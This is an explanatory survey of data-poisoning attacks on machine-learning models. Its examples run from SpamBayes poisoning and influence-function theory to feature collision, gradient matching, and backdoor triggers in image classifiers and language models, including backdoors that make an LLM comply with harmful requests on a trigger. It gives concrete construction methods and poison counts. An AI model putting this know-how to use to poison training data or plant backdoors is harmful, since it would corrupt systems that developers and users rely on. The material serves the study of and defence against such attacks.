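# Data poisoning of offline training: how manipulated collection, labelling and validation make a model give chosen outputs

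## What data poisoning is and how offline training works

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, changes, relabels or removes items so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The model may, for example, get one particular input wrong, favour one manufacturer over its rival, or drop its safeguards when a prompt contains a secret phrase. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning as an attack on the training stage, separate from attacks on a model already in use.

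Offline training means training a model on a dataset that is collected in advance and does not change during training. Developers build most image classifiers and language models this way, as well as systems that learn from logs of past decisions. A spam filter goes through the same stages, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### A spam filter from collection to deployment

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to poison SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They considered an organisation that runs one shared filter for all its staff.

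The organisation first collects the messages its staff receive. Someone, or some rule, labels each message as spam or as "ham", the field's word for legitimate mail. A data check may follow, to throw out items that look broken, duplicated or harmful. Then comes training, which for SpamBayes is mostly counting. Each word $w$ gets a raw spam score

$$P(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of the training set's spam messages that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of its ham messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value.) For a new message, the filter combines the scores of at most 150 of its most telling words into a single number between 0 and 1. The organisation tests the filter on messages it held out of training, and if the results look good, deploys it. By default a message scoring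 up to 0.15 counts as ham, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

An attacker can poison this filter just by sending email to the organisation. Nelson and colleagues filled their attack emails with tens of thousands of ordinary words found in legitimate mail. The organisation labels these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat each of those words as slightly stronger evidence of spam.

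Attack emails can make a word look much more suspicious to a spam filter. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a rare word that occurs in nine ham messages and one spam message has a raw score of 0.10. Adding 100 attack emails that contain the word and are labelled as spam raises its score to 0.92. The same attack on a common word, found in 450 ham and 50 spam messages, raises its score only from 0.10 to 0.25.

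In the experiments, attack emails built from a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training messages. The attack emails were spam, so an audit of their labels would have found no errors.

A system that learns continuously has no such fixed dataset, because it updates itself on new inputs while in service. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users. A filter that an organisation retrains every week still trains offline in the sense used here, because each batch of data is fixed before the training run begins. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists this kind of target alongside online learners.

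Language models go through the sequence more than once. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses mostly web text, and the "label" for each stretch of text is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or agent, using written answers, graded tasks and preference data (pairs of answers with a record of which one a rater preferred). Each stage has its own data suppliers, which gives attackers different opportunities to poison the data. NIST notes that instruction data and human feedback may, by design, come from a large number of people.

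### Two meanings of "validation"

Engineers use "validation" for two quite different activities, and a pipeline can pass one while failing the other.

"Validation" can mean a data check, which examines training items before training starts, or the use of a validation set, a collection of held-out examples on which developers measure a trained model and choose between versions of it. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, uses the second meaning. It defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its learning process, and reserves "testing data" for an independent evaluation before the system goes into service. The article also allows the validation set to be part of the training set. If the collection was poisoned before it was split, some of the poison may end up in the data used to evaluate the model.

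Nelson and colleagues built a check for training data. For each candidate email, they trained small filters with and without it, and rejected the email if adding it made the filters noticeably worse at classifying other messages. The check caught every attack email that contained a very large vocabulary and flagged no innocent ones. It failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants to block one specific future message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing the words that message will probably use. Because the message has not arrived yet, the check can't detect the harm by testing the filters on existing emails.

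Held-out tests have much the same limitation. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some target. The attacker's model must therefore reach that target, and the planted behaviour must appear only on inputs that the set is unlikely to contain.

### What the attacker can do, know and want

The spam formula shows the effects of the four kinds of tampering. Adding emails raised the rare word's score from 0.10 to 0.92. Relabelling its nine ham messages as spam would raise it to 1. Deleting eight of the nine instead would raise it to 0.50 and leave no false or odd item to find. Modifying messages, for example by inserting the word into existing spam, changes the same counts.

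In most published attacks, the attacker only adds data to the training set. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) explained in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that this is because an outsider usually cannot alter an existing training database but can often supply new data to it. Security companies, for instance, collect malware samples from the open internet, where malware authors can leave whatever they like. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction data, the attacker may insert only a few instruction-and-answer pairs and may not alter the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data.

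Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they alter the labels, the inputs or both. An attacker may not control the labels. For example, someone who submits malware to a shared collection chooses the file, but antivirus software may label it. Researchers call poisoning without control over the labels a "clean-label" attack.

The outsourced trainer in *BadNets* is at the other extreme and may change anything, including the finished weights. NIST calls direct control of the model "model poisoning", which goes beyond data poisoning. Gu and colleagues, however, planted their backdoors mainly through the training set.

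The attacker's knowledge varies just as widely. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who fully knows the training data and the algorithm. They conceded that this is generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst case; an attacker without the real data could practise on a substitute set from the same source. The spammer with the long word list needs to know little more than the language of the victim's mail. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who only posts comments on public web pages and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. This attacker can still learn about the defences by downloading published filtering tools and testing the comments on them first.

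Attackers' oldest aim is to make a system useless, as in the 36% result. This sabotage is hard to hide because it lowers ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack instead tries to cause a particular output on particular inputs. The simplest case is one wrong answer, like the blocked bid. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a visual mark.

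With language models, the chosen output can be an opinion or compliance with a harmful request. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company in a pair, such as Boeing and Airbus, then measured which name the model gave a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them.

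### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Unlike poisoning, evasion changes only the input at run time and leaves the model as it was. For example, a spammer might swap suspicious words for synonyms to get a message past a filter. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

The boundary is harder to draw for text that a deployed system looks up. Many assistants search documents or web pages before answering, and an attacker who controls such a page can put false claims or hidden instructions there. NIST calls the hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. Many writers still call such documents "poisoned", but Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the word alone is insufficient, because people apply it to pretraining data, document stores, an assistant's stored memory, benchmarks and even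 monitoring logs. Natanzi and Tang distinguish attackers who influence training data from those who control content for later retrieval, and say the two require different defences.

One way to tell the two attacks apart is to ask what happens if the attacker's text is deleted. A system that looks the text up will stop finding it, unless it kept a copy. A model that trained on the text keeps whatever it learned, and the developer may have to retrain it. The same malicious web comment could be used in both attacks if a crawler collects it for training and a search tool later retrieves it. A backdoor also depends on both training data and later input, because the attacker must poison the data and then either get the trigger into an input or count on somebody else to type it.

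### How researchers measure an attack

Suppose an attacker wants spam containing an odd phrase to reach people's inboxes, and gets 50 such messages into a training set with the label "ham" (not spam). The set has 10,000 messages, including these. The poison count, the number of poisoned examples, is 50. The poisoning rate, their share of the training set, is 0.5%.

After training, the developer tries the filter on 1,000 ordinary held-out messages and it sorts 970 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 97%. A researcher then tries 200 spam messages that contain the phrase, and 180 reach the inbox, so the attack success rate is 90%.

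Both percentages need to be compared with those of a filter trained on unpoisoned data. If that filter also scores 97% on ordinary mail and lets 10 of the 200 through, the poison raised the success rate from 5% to 90% without reducing measured accuracy on ordinary mail. If it already lets 150 through, the poison raised the success rate only from 75% to 90%.

The poisoning rate depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In the SpamBayes experiments, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages. Each email held a huge vocabulary, so together they contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or roughly 86% of the tokens in the training set. For language models, Graf and colleagues measure the rate in tokens, and their highest rate was 0.1%.

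Souly and colleagues trained models of different sizes, each on a training set proportional to its size, and put the same 250 poisoned documents in every set. The documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. This suggests that the number of poisoned documents is often a better guide to danger than their share of the training data.

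"Accuracy" needs a careful definition when the output is free text. In one of their experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and clean accuracy meant the share of trigger-free outputs that stayed in English. A model could score perfectly on that measure and still write bad English. *PoisonForge* sets a broader standard, under which the planted content should appear reliably on the target task and seldom elsewhere, and other answers should be as good as those from a model trained on clean data.

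### A short history

According to Gu and colleagues, attacks on machine learning began with spam filters, which spammers tried to evade and to corrupt. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and the SpamBayes work followed in 2008. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. In a test of telling two handwritten digits apart, with 100 training examples, adding a single calculated point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they showed. All of these early attacks on classifiers could work even if the damage was visible. *BadNets* introduced hidden attacks on image classifiers in 2017, with a road-sign detector that classified more than 90% of specially marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while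 its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three percentage points of normal. Researchers later planted backdoors in language models, through fine-tuning data and human feedback in 2023 and through pretraining data in 2024. The 250-document result came in 2025, from experiments in which Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

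## Why a few examples can change a model's answer

In the spam filter, 100 attack emails greatly changed the score of a rare word but hardly changed the score of a common one, because few clean messages contained the rare word. Something similar happens in models that learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. A few poisoned examples can change the model's answer to one kind of input if little in the clean data counteracts them.

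### One optimisation problem inside another

Researchers usually write poisoning as a problem with two levels. The developer picks the parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) that give the lowest loss $L$ on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned examples $P$ together. The attacker chooses $P$ beforehand, anticipating that training run, and scores the finished model with some function $A$:

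$$\max_{P}\; A\big(\hat\theta(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D \cup P,\, \theta)$$

The choice of $A$ determines the kind of attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one formula for both main kinds. An attacker who wants general damage measures the model's error on a representative validation set, while a targeted attacker measures it only on the inputs whose answers they want to change.

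In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) formulated the poisoning problem mathematically for a classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The attacker adds a fixed number of rows with preset labels and chooses the rows' features to raise the loss on the clean training data. The developer's loss includes a penalty on large weights, but the attacker's score does not.

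The obvious way to solve this, training a model on each of many candidate sets $P$, is very slow. When the training loss has a single minimum, as it does here, the attacker can replace each training run with an equation that sets the slope of the loss to zero, because the slope is zero only at that minimum. Even then, the attacker's problem has many local optima, so a search can easily stop at an attack that is only better than similar ones. Costa and colleagues tightened the bounds on how damaging the best attack could be, but still found it hard to prove that any particular attack was the best. The damage measured from one attack is therefore a lower limit on the possible damage.

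### How a gradient finds a damaging example

Biggio and colleagues had used the same shortcut in 2012 against support vector machines. The decision boundary of a support vector machine depends only on some of its training points, the support vectors, which lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

Biggio and colleagues began their attack on the handwritten digits with a copy of a training image, say a 7, relabelled as a 1. They then worked out how the loss on 500 held-out images would change if each pixel of the copy became slightly lighter or darker. This calculation had to account for the fact that changing the copy also changes the trained classifier. The conditions that hold at the classifier's optimum link the weight of every support vector to the copy. As long as the same points remain support vectors, a small change in the copy changes the classifier smoothly, and a matrix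 formula gives that change without retraining. They altered the copy slightly in the direction that raised the loss fastest, updated the classifier and repeated this until the loss stopped rising.

The optimised image did far more harm than the relabelled copy it started from. Optimisation also straightened the lower stroke of the 7, making it look more like a 1, and rounded the bottom of a 9 labelled as an 8. Adding more attack points steadily increased the error.

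Biggio and colleagues aimed to increase the model's overall error, but the same procedure would work with a few chosen inputs in place of the 500 images. It requires control of the labels, which they called an important practical limitation.

### What a small share of poison does

A short calculation shows why a targeted attack can be so much cheaper than general sabotage. Suppose poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, so that the developer minimises

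$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss and $\theta_\varepsilon$ those that minimise the mixture. The slope is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$ for every small $\varepsilon$. Differentiating that equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

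$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + g = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the clean loss at $\theta_0$ (its matrix of second derivatives), and $g$ is the gradient of the poisoned loss minus that of the clean loss. The clean gradient is zero at $\theta_0$, so $g$ is the gradient that the poisoned examples produce at the clean model's parameters.

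The formula comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to estimate how much a prediction depends on each training example. They checked the estimates on a simple digit classifier by removing 500 influential training images, one at a time, and retraining. The predicted changes closely matched the real ones.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the clean data tightly constrain a parameter, the loss rises steeply on either side of its value, so the poison moves it very little. An equal pull from the poison moves the parameters much further in a direction where the clean data hardly vary, because the loss there is nearly flat.

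Now compare two effects of this shift. The model's output $f(x)$ on a chosen input changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\, \nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The average clean loss behaves differently because the model started at its minimum, where a small step in any direction costs almost nothing. It rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

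With a tenth of the poison, the attacker changes the chosen output a tenth as much but does only a hundredth of the damage to the model's average performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that this damage grows with the square of the amount of poison for any model whose losses are smooth enough (mathematically, analytic) and whose loss on clean data curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

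### A regression with 20 poisoned rows

A model with a single weight shows how large the difference can be. Its training set has 10,000 clean rows, all with the answer 0, and 20 poisoned rows with the answer 1. A trigger feature is 1 in the poisoned rows and 0 in the clean rows. The model's output is the weight $w$ times this feature. The developer minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of $w^2$.

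The clean rows add nothing to the loss, whatever the weight, because their feature is 0 and so is their answer. That leaves

$$20(1-w)^2 + w^2$$

which is lowest at $w = 20/21$, or about 0.95. The model now answers 0.95 whenever the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A million more clean rows would make no difference. (A constant term in the model would not help either, since the clean rows would keep it at about 0.0001.)

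Without the trigger feature, the poisoned rows look exactly like the clean ones, so the model must give every row the same output $c$. The loss becomes $10{,}000c^2 + 20(1-c)^2$, which is lowest at $c = 20/10{,}020$, or about 0.002. The same 20 rows therefore move the output almost 500 times less than they do with the trigger. The squared error on each clean row is about $0.002^2$, or four millionths, which is consistent with the quadratic law.

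In many cases, some clean rows also contain the feature. Its weight falls to about 0.49 with 20 such rows and to 0.09 with 200. Clean rows protected the common word in the spam filter in the same way.

The result also depends on the penalty. With $k$ poisoned rows and a penalty of $\lambda w^2$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{k}{k+\lambda}$$

so the size of the clean dataset matters only if $\lambda$ grows with it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Some developers minimise the average error plus a fixed penalty, which is equivalent to minimising the summed error with a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of rows. For 20 poisoned rows, the outputs are:

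| Clean rows | No trigger feature | Trigger, penalty fixed at 1 | Trigger, penalty of 0.001 per clean row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The attacker needs a certain number of rows when the penalty is fixed, but a certain share of the rows when it grows. The fixed-penalty column resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed in language models is nearly constant, although a one-weight model can't explain why about 250 were enough.

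Developers may also tune the penalty to the data. Costa and colleagues describe 2021 experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues where the tuned penalty rose with the number of poisoned points. The higher penalty made the model more stable, but it generally pushed the weights towards zero, including the useful ones.

### Features that clean data leave unused

The regression's trigger works so well because no clean row contains it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches much the same conclusion theoretically for larger models, showing that the best trigger changes the input in the direction where clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed, provided the model is flexible enough to detect the difference. Images often have such directions, for example pixels near the border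 that are always black.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker knows the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training settings, but none of the individual rows. A large feature value makes up for having only one poisoned example. In the regression above, one poisoned row with a trigger value of 4.5 has about the same effect as 20 rows with a value of 1, as long as the attacker also uses 4.5 when triggering the backdoor later.

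Peinemann and colleagues also proved that when a linear model is poisoned along a direction the clean data don't use, it gives exactly the same answers on clean data as a model trained without the poison. In that case, the strength the poisoned example needs doesn't depend on the number of clean rows. If the clean data do use the direction, their guarantee requires a strength that grows with the dataset, although much weaker examples reached 100% attack success in their experiments on real data. They did not study whether a data check would notice such an extreme row.

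A stronger trigger can make an attack less effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that, in models with many features, the response to a trigger peaks at a finite trigger strength, and reports the same pattern in an image network. The regression shows a simple version of this. A model can fit one poisoned row with a trigger value of 4.5 using a weight of only 0.21, whereas a value of 1 produces a weight of 0.5. If someone later presents the trigger at the ordinary value of 1, the model trained on the stronger trigger responds more weakly.

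### Measured damage in language models

Halder and colleagues tested the quadratic law on language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They trained each poisoned model alongside a clean one with the same design, amount of text and training schedule. The poison was short chats in which a trigger preceded either random characters or a passage in French. They measured perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text, on clean web pages.

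The increase in perplexity followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ would be 2 if the theory applied directly, but it was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. It started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones as training went on. This matters in practice because cutting the poison tenfold cuts the increase in perplexity a hundredfold if $a$ is 2, but only about 32-fold if $a$ is 1.5.

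Part of the departure arises because developers stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and because the training loss and the loss on new text have slightly different minima. The clean loss therefore still has a slope where training ends, which adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. But this can only mix the exponents 1 and 2, so Halder and colleagues looked for something that would produce truly fractional exponents.

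Their proposal starts from the many directions in which a language model's loss is almost flat. Training moves quickly along steep directions and slowly along flat ones, so a run of length $T$ has in effect learned only the directions above some level of curvature. As training continues, it reaches flatter and flatter directions. The part of the clean signal still to be learned shrinks like $T^{-\beta}$, while the effect of the poison grows like $T^{\gamma}$, because a small pull moves the parameters a long way where the loss is flat. Around the time when the two effects balance, the damage follows

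$$\varepsilon^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ is three times $\gamma$, for instance, the exponent is 1.5.

Halder and colleagues solved a related regression model exactly, and simulations matched the predicted exponents. In that model, the poison's effect depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. Plentiful clean data dilutes the poison for every parameter. When clean data is scarce, a poisoned example occasionally makes a large change to a parameter that few clean examples constrain, much like the trigger weight above. In one version of the model, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data.

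The link to real language models is much less certain. Measurements on one model of 168 million parameters suggested that it had as many nearly flat directions as the account requires. But Halder and colleagues had to assume that their training runs were about as long as the balancing time, and they present the account as a hypothesis. They also used larger shares of poison than most attack studies, and they measured general quality rather than how often the trigger worked. Their results therefore cast doubt on the $\varepsilon^2$ rule for clean damage in language models, which matters for testing, but they do not test the rule that a chosen output shifts in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

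### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$ is accurate only for small shifts. In the regression without a trigger, it gives 0.002, which is almost exactly right. With the trigger and a penalty of 1, it puts the weight at 20 instead of 0.95. This is because it uses only the clean curvature, which in this direction comes entirely from the penalty, and leaves out how the gradient from the poisoned rows shrinks as the model fits them. So when an attack is strong, the formula can give the direction of the shift but may badly overstate its size.

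Judging examples one at a time can also mislead when several poisoned examples have the same effect. Removing one of the 20 poisoned rows lowers the trigger weight only from 0.952 to 0.950, so each row looks harmless on its own, but removing all 20 lowers the weight to zero.

Neural networks break the assumptions more thoroughly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that their curvature matrices have no inverse, because some changes to the parameters leave the loss the same. Researchers therefore have to use an approximation in place of $H^{-1}$. According to Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the usual approximations change the quantity being estimated, so it no longer matches the effect of removing an example and retraining. That effect is also unstable, because two training runs on the same data can differ by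 chance.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the approximations work in small language models. To confirm that a model had learned a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, from the sentences containing it, they trained a second model without any of those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores could identify the sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. In earlier work they cite on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. A low influence score is therefore weak evidence that a training example is harmless.

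## How poisoned examples are built

An attacker who controls the labels can easily make a model misclassify a particular photograph by adding it to the training set with the wrong label. Large networks can fit almost any training example, so they will usually memorise this one. But anyone who checks the photograph will see that its label is wrong, so researchers looked for poisoned images that an honest person would label as the attacker wants.

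### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built poisoned images from two ordinary ones. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a particular photograph of a fish (the target image) "dog". The attacker takes a photograph of a dog (the base image) and changes its pixels so slightly that people still label it "dog". After training on the altered photograph, the model labels the fish "dog" too.

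Most of an image classifier turns pixels into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these to choose a class. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, $t$ for the target and $b$ for the base. The poisoned image is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The term $\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2$ measures how far the image's features are from the fish's. Making it small gives the last layer nearly the same input for both images, hence the name "feature collision". The term $\|x-b\|^2$ measures how far the pixels have moved from the dog photograph, and making it small keeps the image looking like a dog. A larger $\beta$ makes the image look more like the dog but match the fish's features less closely. The attacker starts from the dog photograph and alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a step that moves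 the pixels back towards the dog.

This requires a copy of the network that computes the features, but none of the training data. That is a fairly realistic assumption, because developers with little data often download a published network, freeze it and train only a new last layer. In that case $f$ never changes. If the last layer gives an image the dog score $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$, then

$$|s(p) - s(t)| = |w \cdot (f(p) - f(t))| \le \|w\|\,\|f(p) - f(t)\|$$

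Because the poisoned image is labelled "dog", training pushes its score to the dog side of the boundary. Once that score is past the boundary by more than the right-hand side, the fish's score must be on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a frozen network with 900 dog and 900 fish photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They added one poisoned image, trained the last layer, and repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time. The attack worked every time, while Koh and Liang's influence-based attack worked 57% of the time on the same task. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

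The task favoured the attacker. The new layer had 2,048 weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

### Why full retraining weakens the attack

If the developer retrains every layer, training can also fit the poisoned dog by changing $f$ itself, so that the poisoned image moves back among the other dogs while the fish stays where it was. The inequality above still holds, but the distance on its right-hand side is no longer small.

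Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen in a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In the frozen network, one poisoned image turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. In the fully retrained network, the early layers changed instead, the boundary barely moved, and the attack with a single poisoned image failed.

They recovered part of the effect by blending a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images before optimising them. The shared content made it hard for the network to separate these images from the target, so training moved the target into the wrong class along with them. The network then misclassified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The attack worked better on unusual targets, succeeding on 70% of the airplanes that the clean network was least sure of, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. These runs all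 started from an already trained network and lasted only ten passes over the data, so they are weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

The attacker also has to guess which network the developer will use, since two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by surrounding the target with several poisoned images instead of making them collide with it. The poisoned images form the corners of a region in feature space (a convex polytope) that contains the target. If a linear last layer puts every corner on the dog side of its boundary, everything inside the region, including the target, is on that side too. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this is more reliable than a simple collision, although methods of this family still work best on a pretrained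 network.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks trained from scratch. They started from the crude attack of adding the target to the training data under the wrong label. Training on that example would move the parameters in a direction given by the gradient of its loss. An attacker who can't add it may still be able to alter some correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient moves the parameters in the same direction.

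To see why that is enough, consider one step of ordinary training, $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss on the poisoned training set and $\eta$ is the step size. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on the target with the attacker's label. For a small step,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta') - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, \nabla L(\theta)\rangle$$

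If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the attacker's loss falls. The developer lowers it at every step just by training normally. (The influence formula estimates where training will end, whereas this method works on the steps along the way.)

The attacker therefore chooses small pixel changes $\Delta_i$ to the images $x_i$, with their correct labels $y_i$, to minimise

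$$B(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}},\; \sum_i \nabla \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\big\rangle}{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\| \; \big\|\sum_i \nabla \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\big\|}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It ignores their lengths, which vary too much during training to match. Geiping and colleagues computed the gradients on a single network already trained on clean data. They altered only images from the class that the attacker wanted as the answer, and allowed no pixel value to move by more than a set limit, usually 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

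On CIFAR-10, with pixel values in 1% of the training images changed by up to 16 levels, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. In the same setting, the feature-collision objective succeeded in 1.25% of trials, and *MetaPoison* (2020), an earlier attack that simulates a few steps of the victim's training, succeeded in 42.5%. These averages are fairly rough because they come from ten randomly chosen targets, with eight newly trained networks for each.

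Developers routinely crop, shift and flip training images at random. These changes cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not planned for them, but the rate was 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while optimising the poisoned examples.

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, altering 0.05% of them by at most 8 levels was enough for an 80% success rate against ResNet-18. Computing the changes took under four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that *MetaPoison* would take over 500 days. Their theory guarantees success only if the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them at just one set of parameters. In an experiment, the average alignment did stay positive throughout a poisoned training run, but not throughout a clean one.

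### Planting a trigger

Each of these attacks is built for one image. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that mirroring the target image cut the success of feature collision from 92% to 7%. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook a certain car can't count on the camera taking the exact photograph the attack was built for. A trigger avoids this problem because it works on any image that contains it.

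Gu and colleagues demonstrated the basic method on images of handwritten digits. They chose a trigger, either one bright pixel or a small pattern, in a corner that is always dark in the real images. They then copied a random selection of training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted and trained the network on the enlarged set.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At worst, the network failed to give the attacker's label to 0.09% of the triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to label each triggered digit as the next one up, so it had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. This worked on more than 99% of images. However, the poisoning rates were high, at around 10% or more, and the researchers sometimes had to adjust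 the training settings, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

For the road signs, Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a sticky note, onto photographs of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The bomb and the flower each worked on 94% of stop signs and the yellow square on 90%. Average accuracy fell only slightly, but in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When they stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

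Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a few labelled images. They attacked a face-recognition network, using a dataset of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. To make the network mistake one person for another, they added five slightly noisy copies of the first person's photograph, labelled with the second person's name. This was the same crude attack as before, and it worked on new noisy copies in all ten experiments.

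They also built a trigger that anyone could wear by drawing the same glasses on photographs of many different people and labelling every photograph with the target person's name. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 such images gave a success rate of about 90%. To make the poison harder to spot, they tried drawing the glasses at 20% opacity in the training images and using full opacity only in the attack. The success rate for the purple sunglasses still exceeded 90% with 57 images. Large black-framed reading glasses reached only 7%, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

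Those 57 images made up a tenth or more of the images labelled with the target's name, since the dataset averaged about 470 images per person. Their share of the whole dataset, about 0.01%, understates the size of the attack.

Real glasses were less reliable than drawn ones. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing real glasses, and added both real and edited photographs of other people to the training set. With real sunglasses, 40 poisoned images produced a 100% success rate for two of the friends, but 200 did not for the other three.

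### Why clean accuracy hardly moves

As in the one-weight regression, nothing in the clean data weakens the new association. A large network also has room to store the association separately. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond only to the trigger. In the road-sign network, they found three groups of neurons near the end of the network that became active only when the trigger was present.

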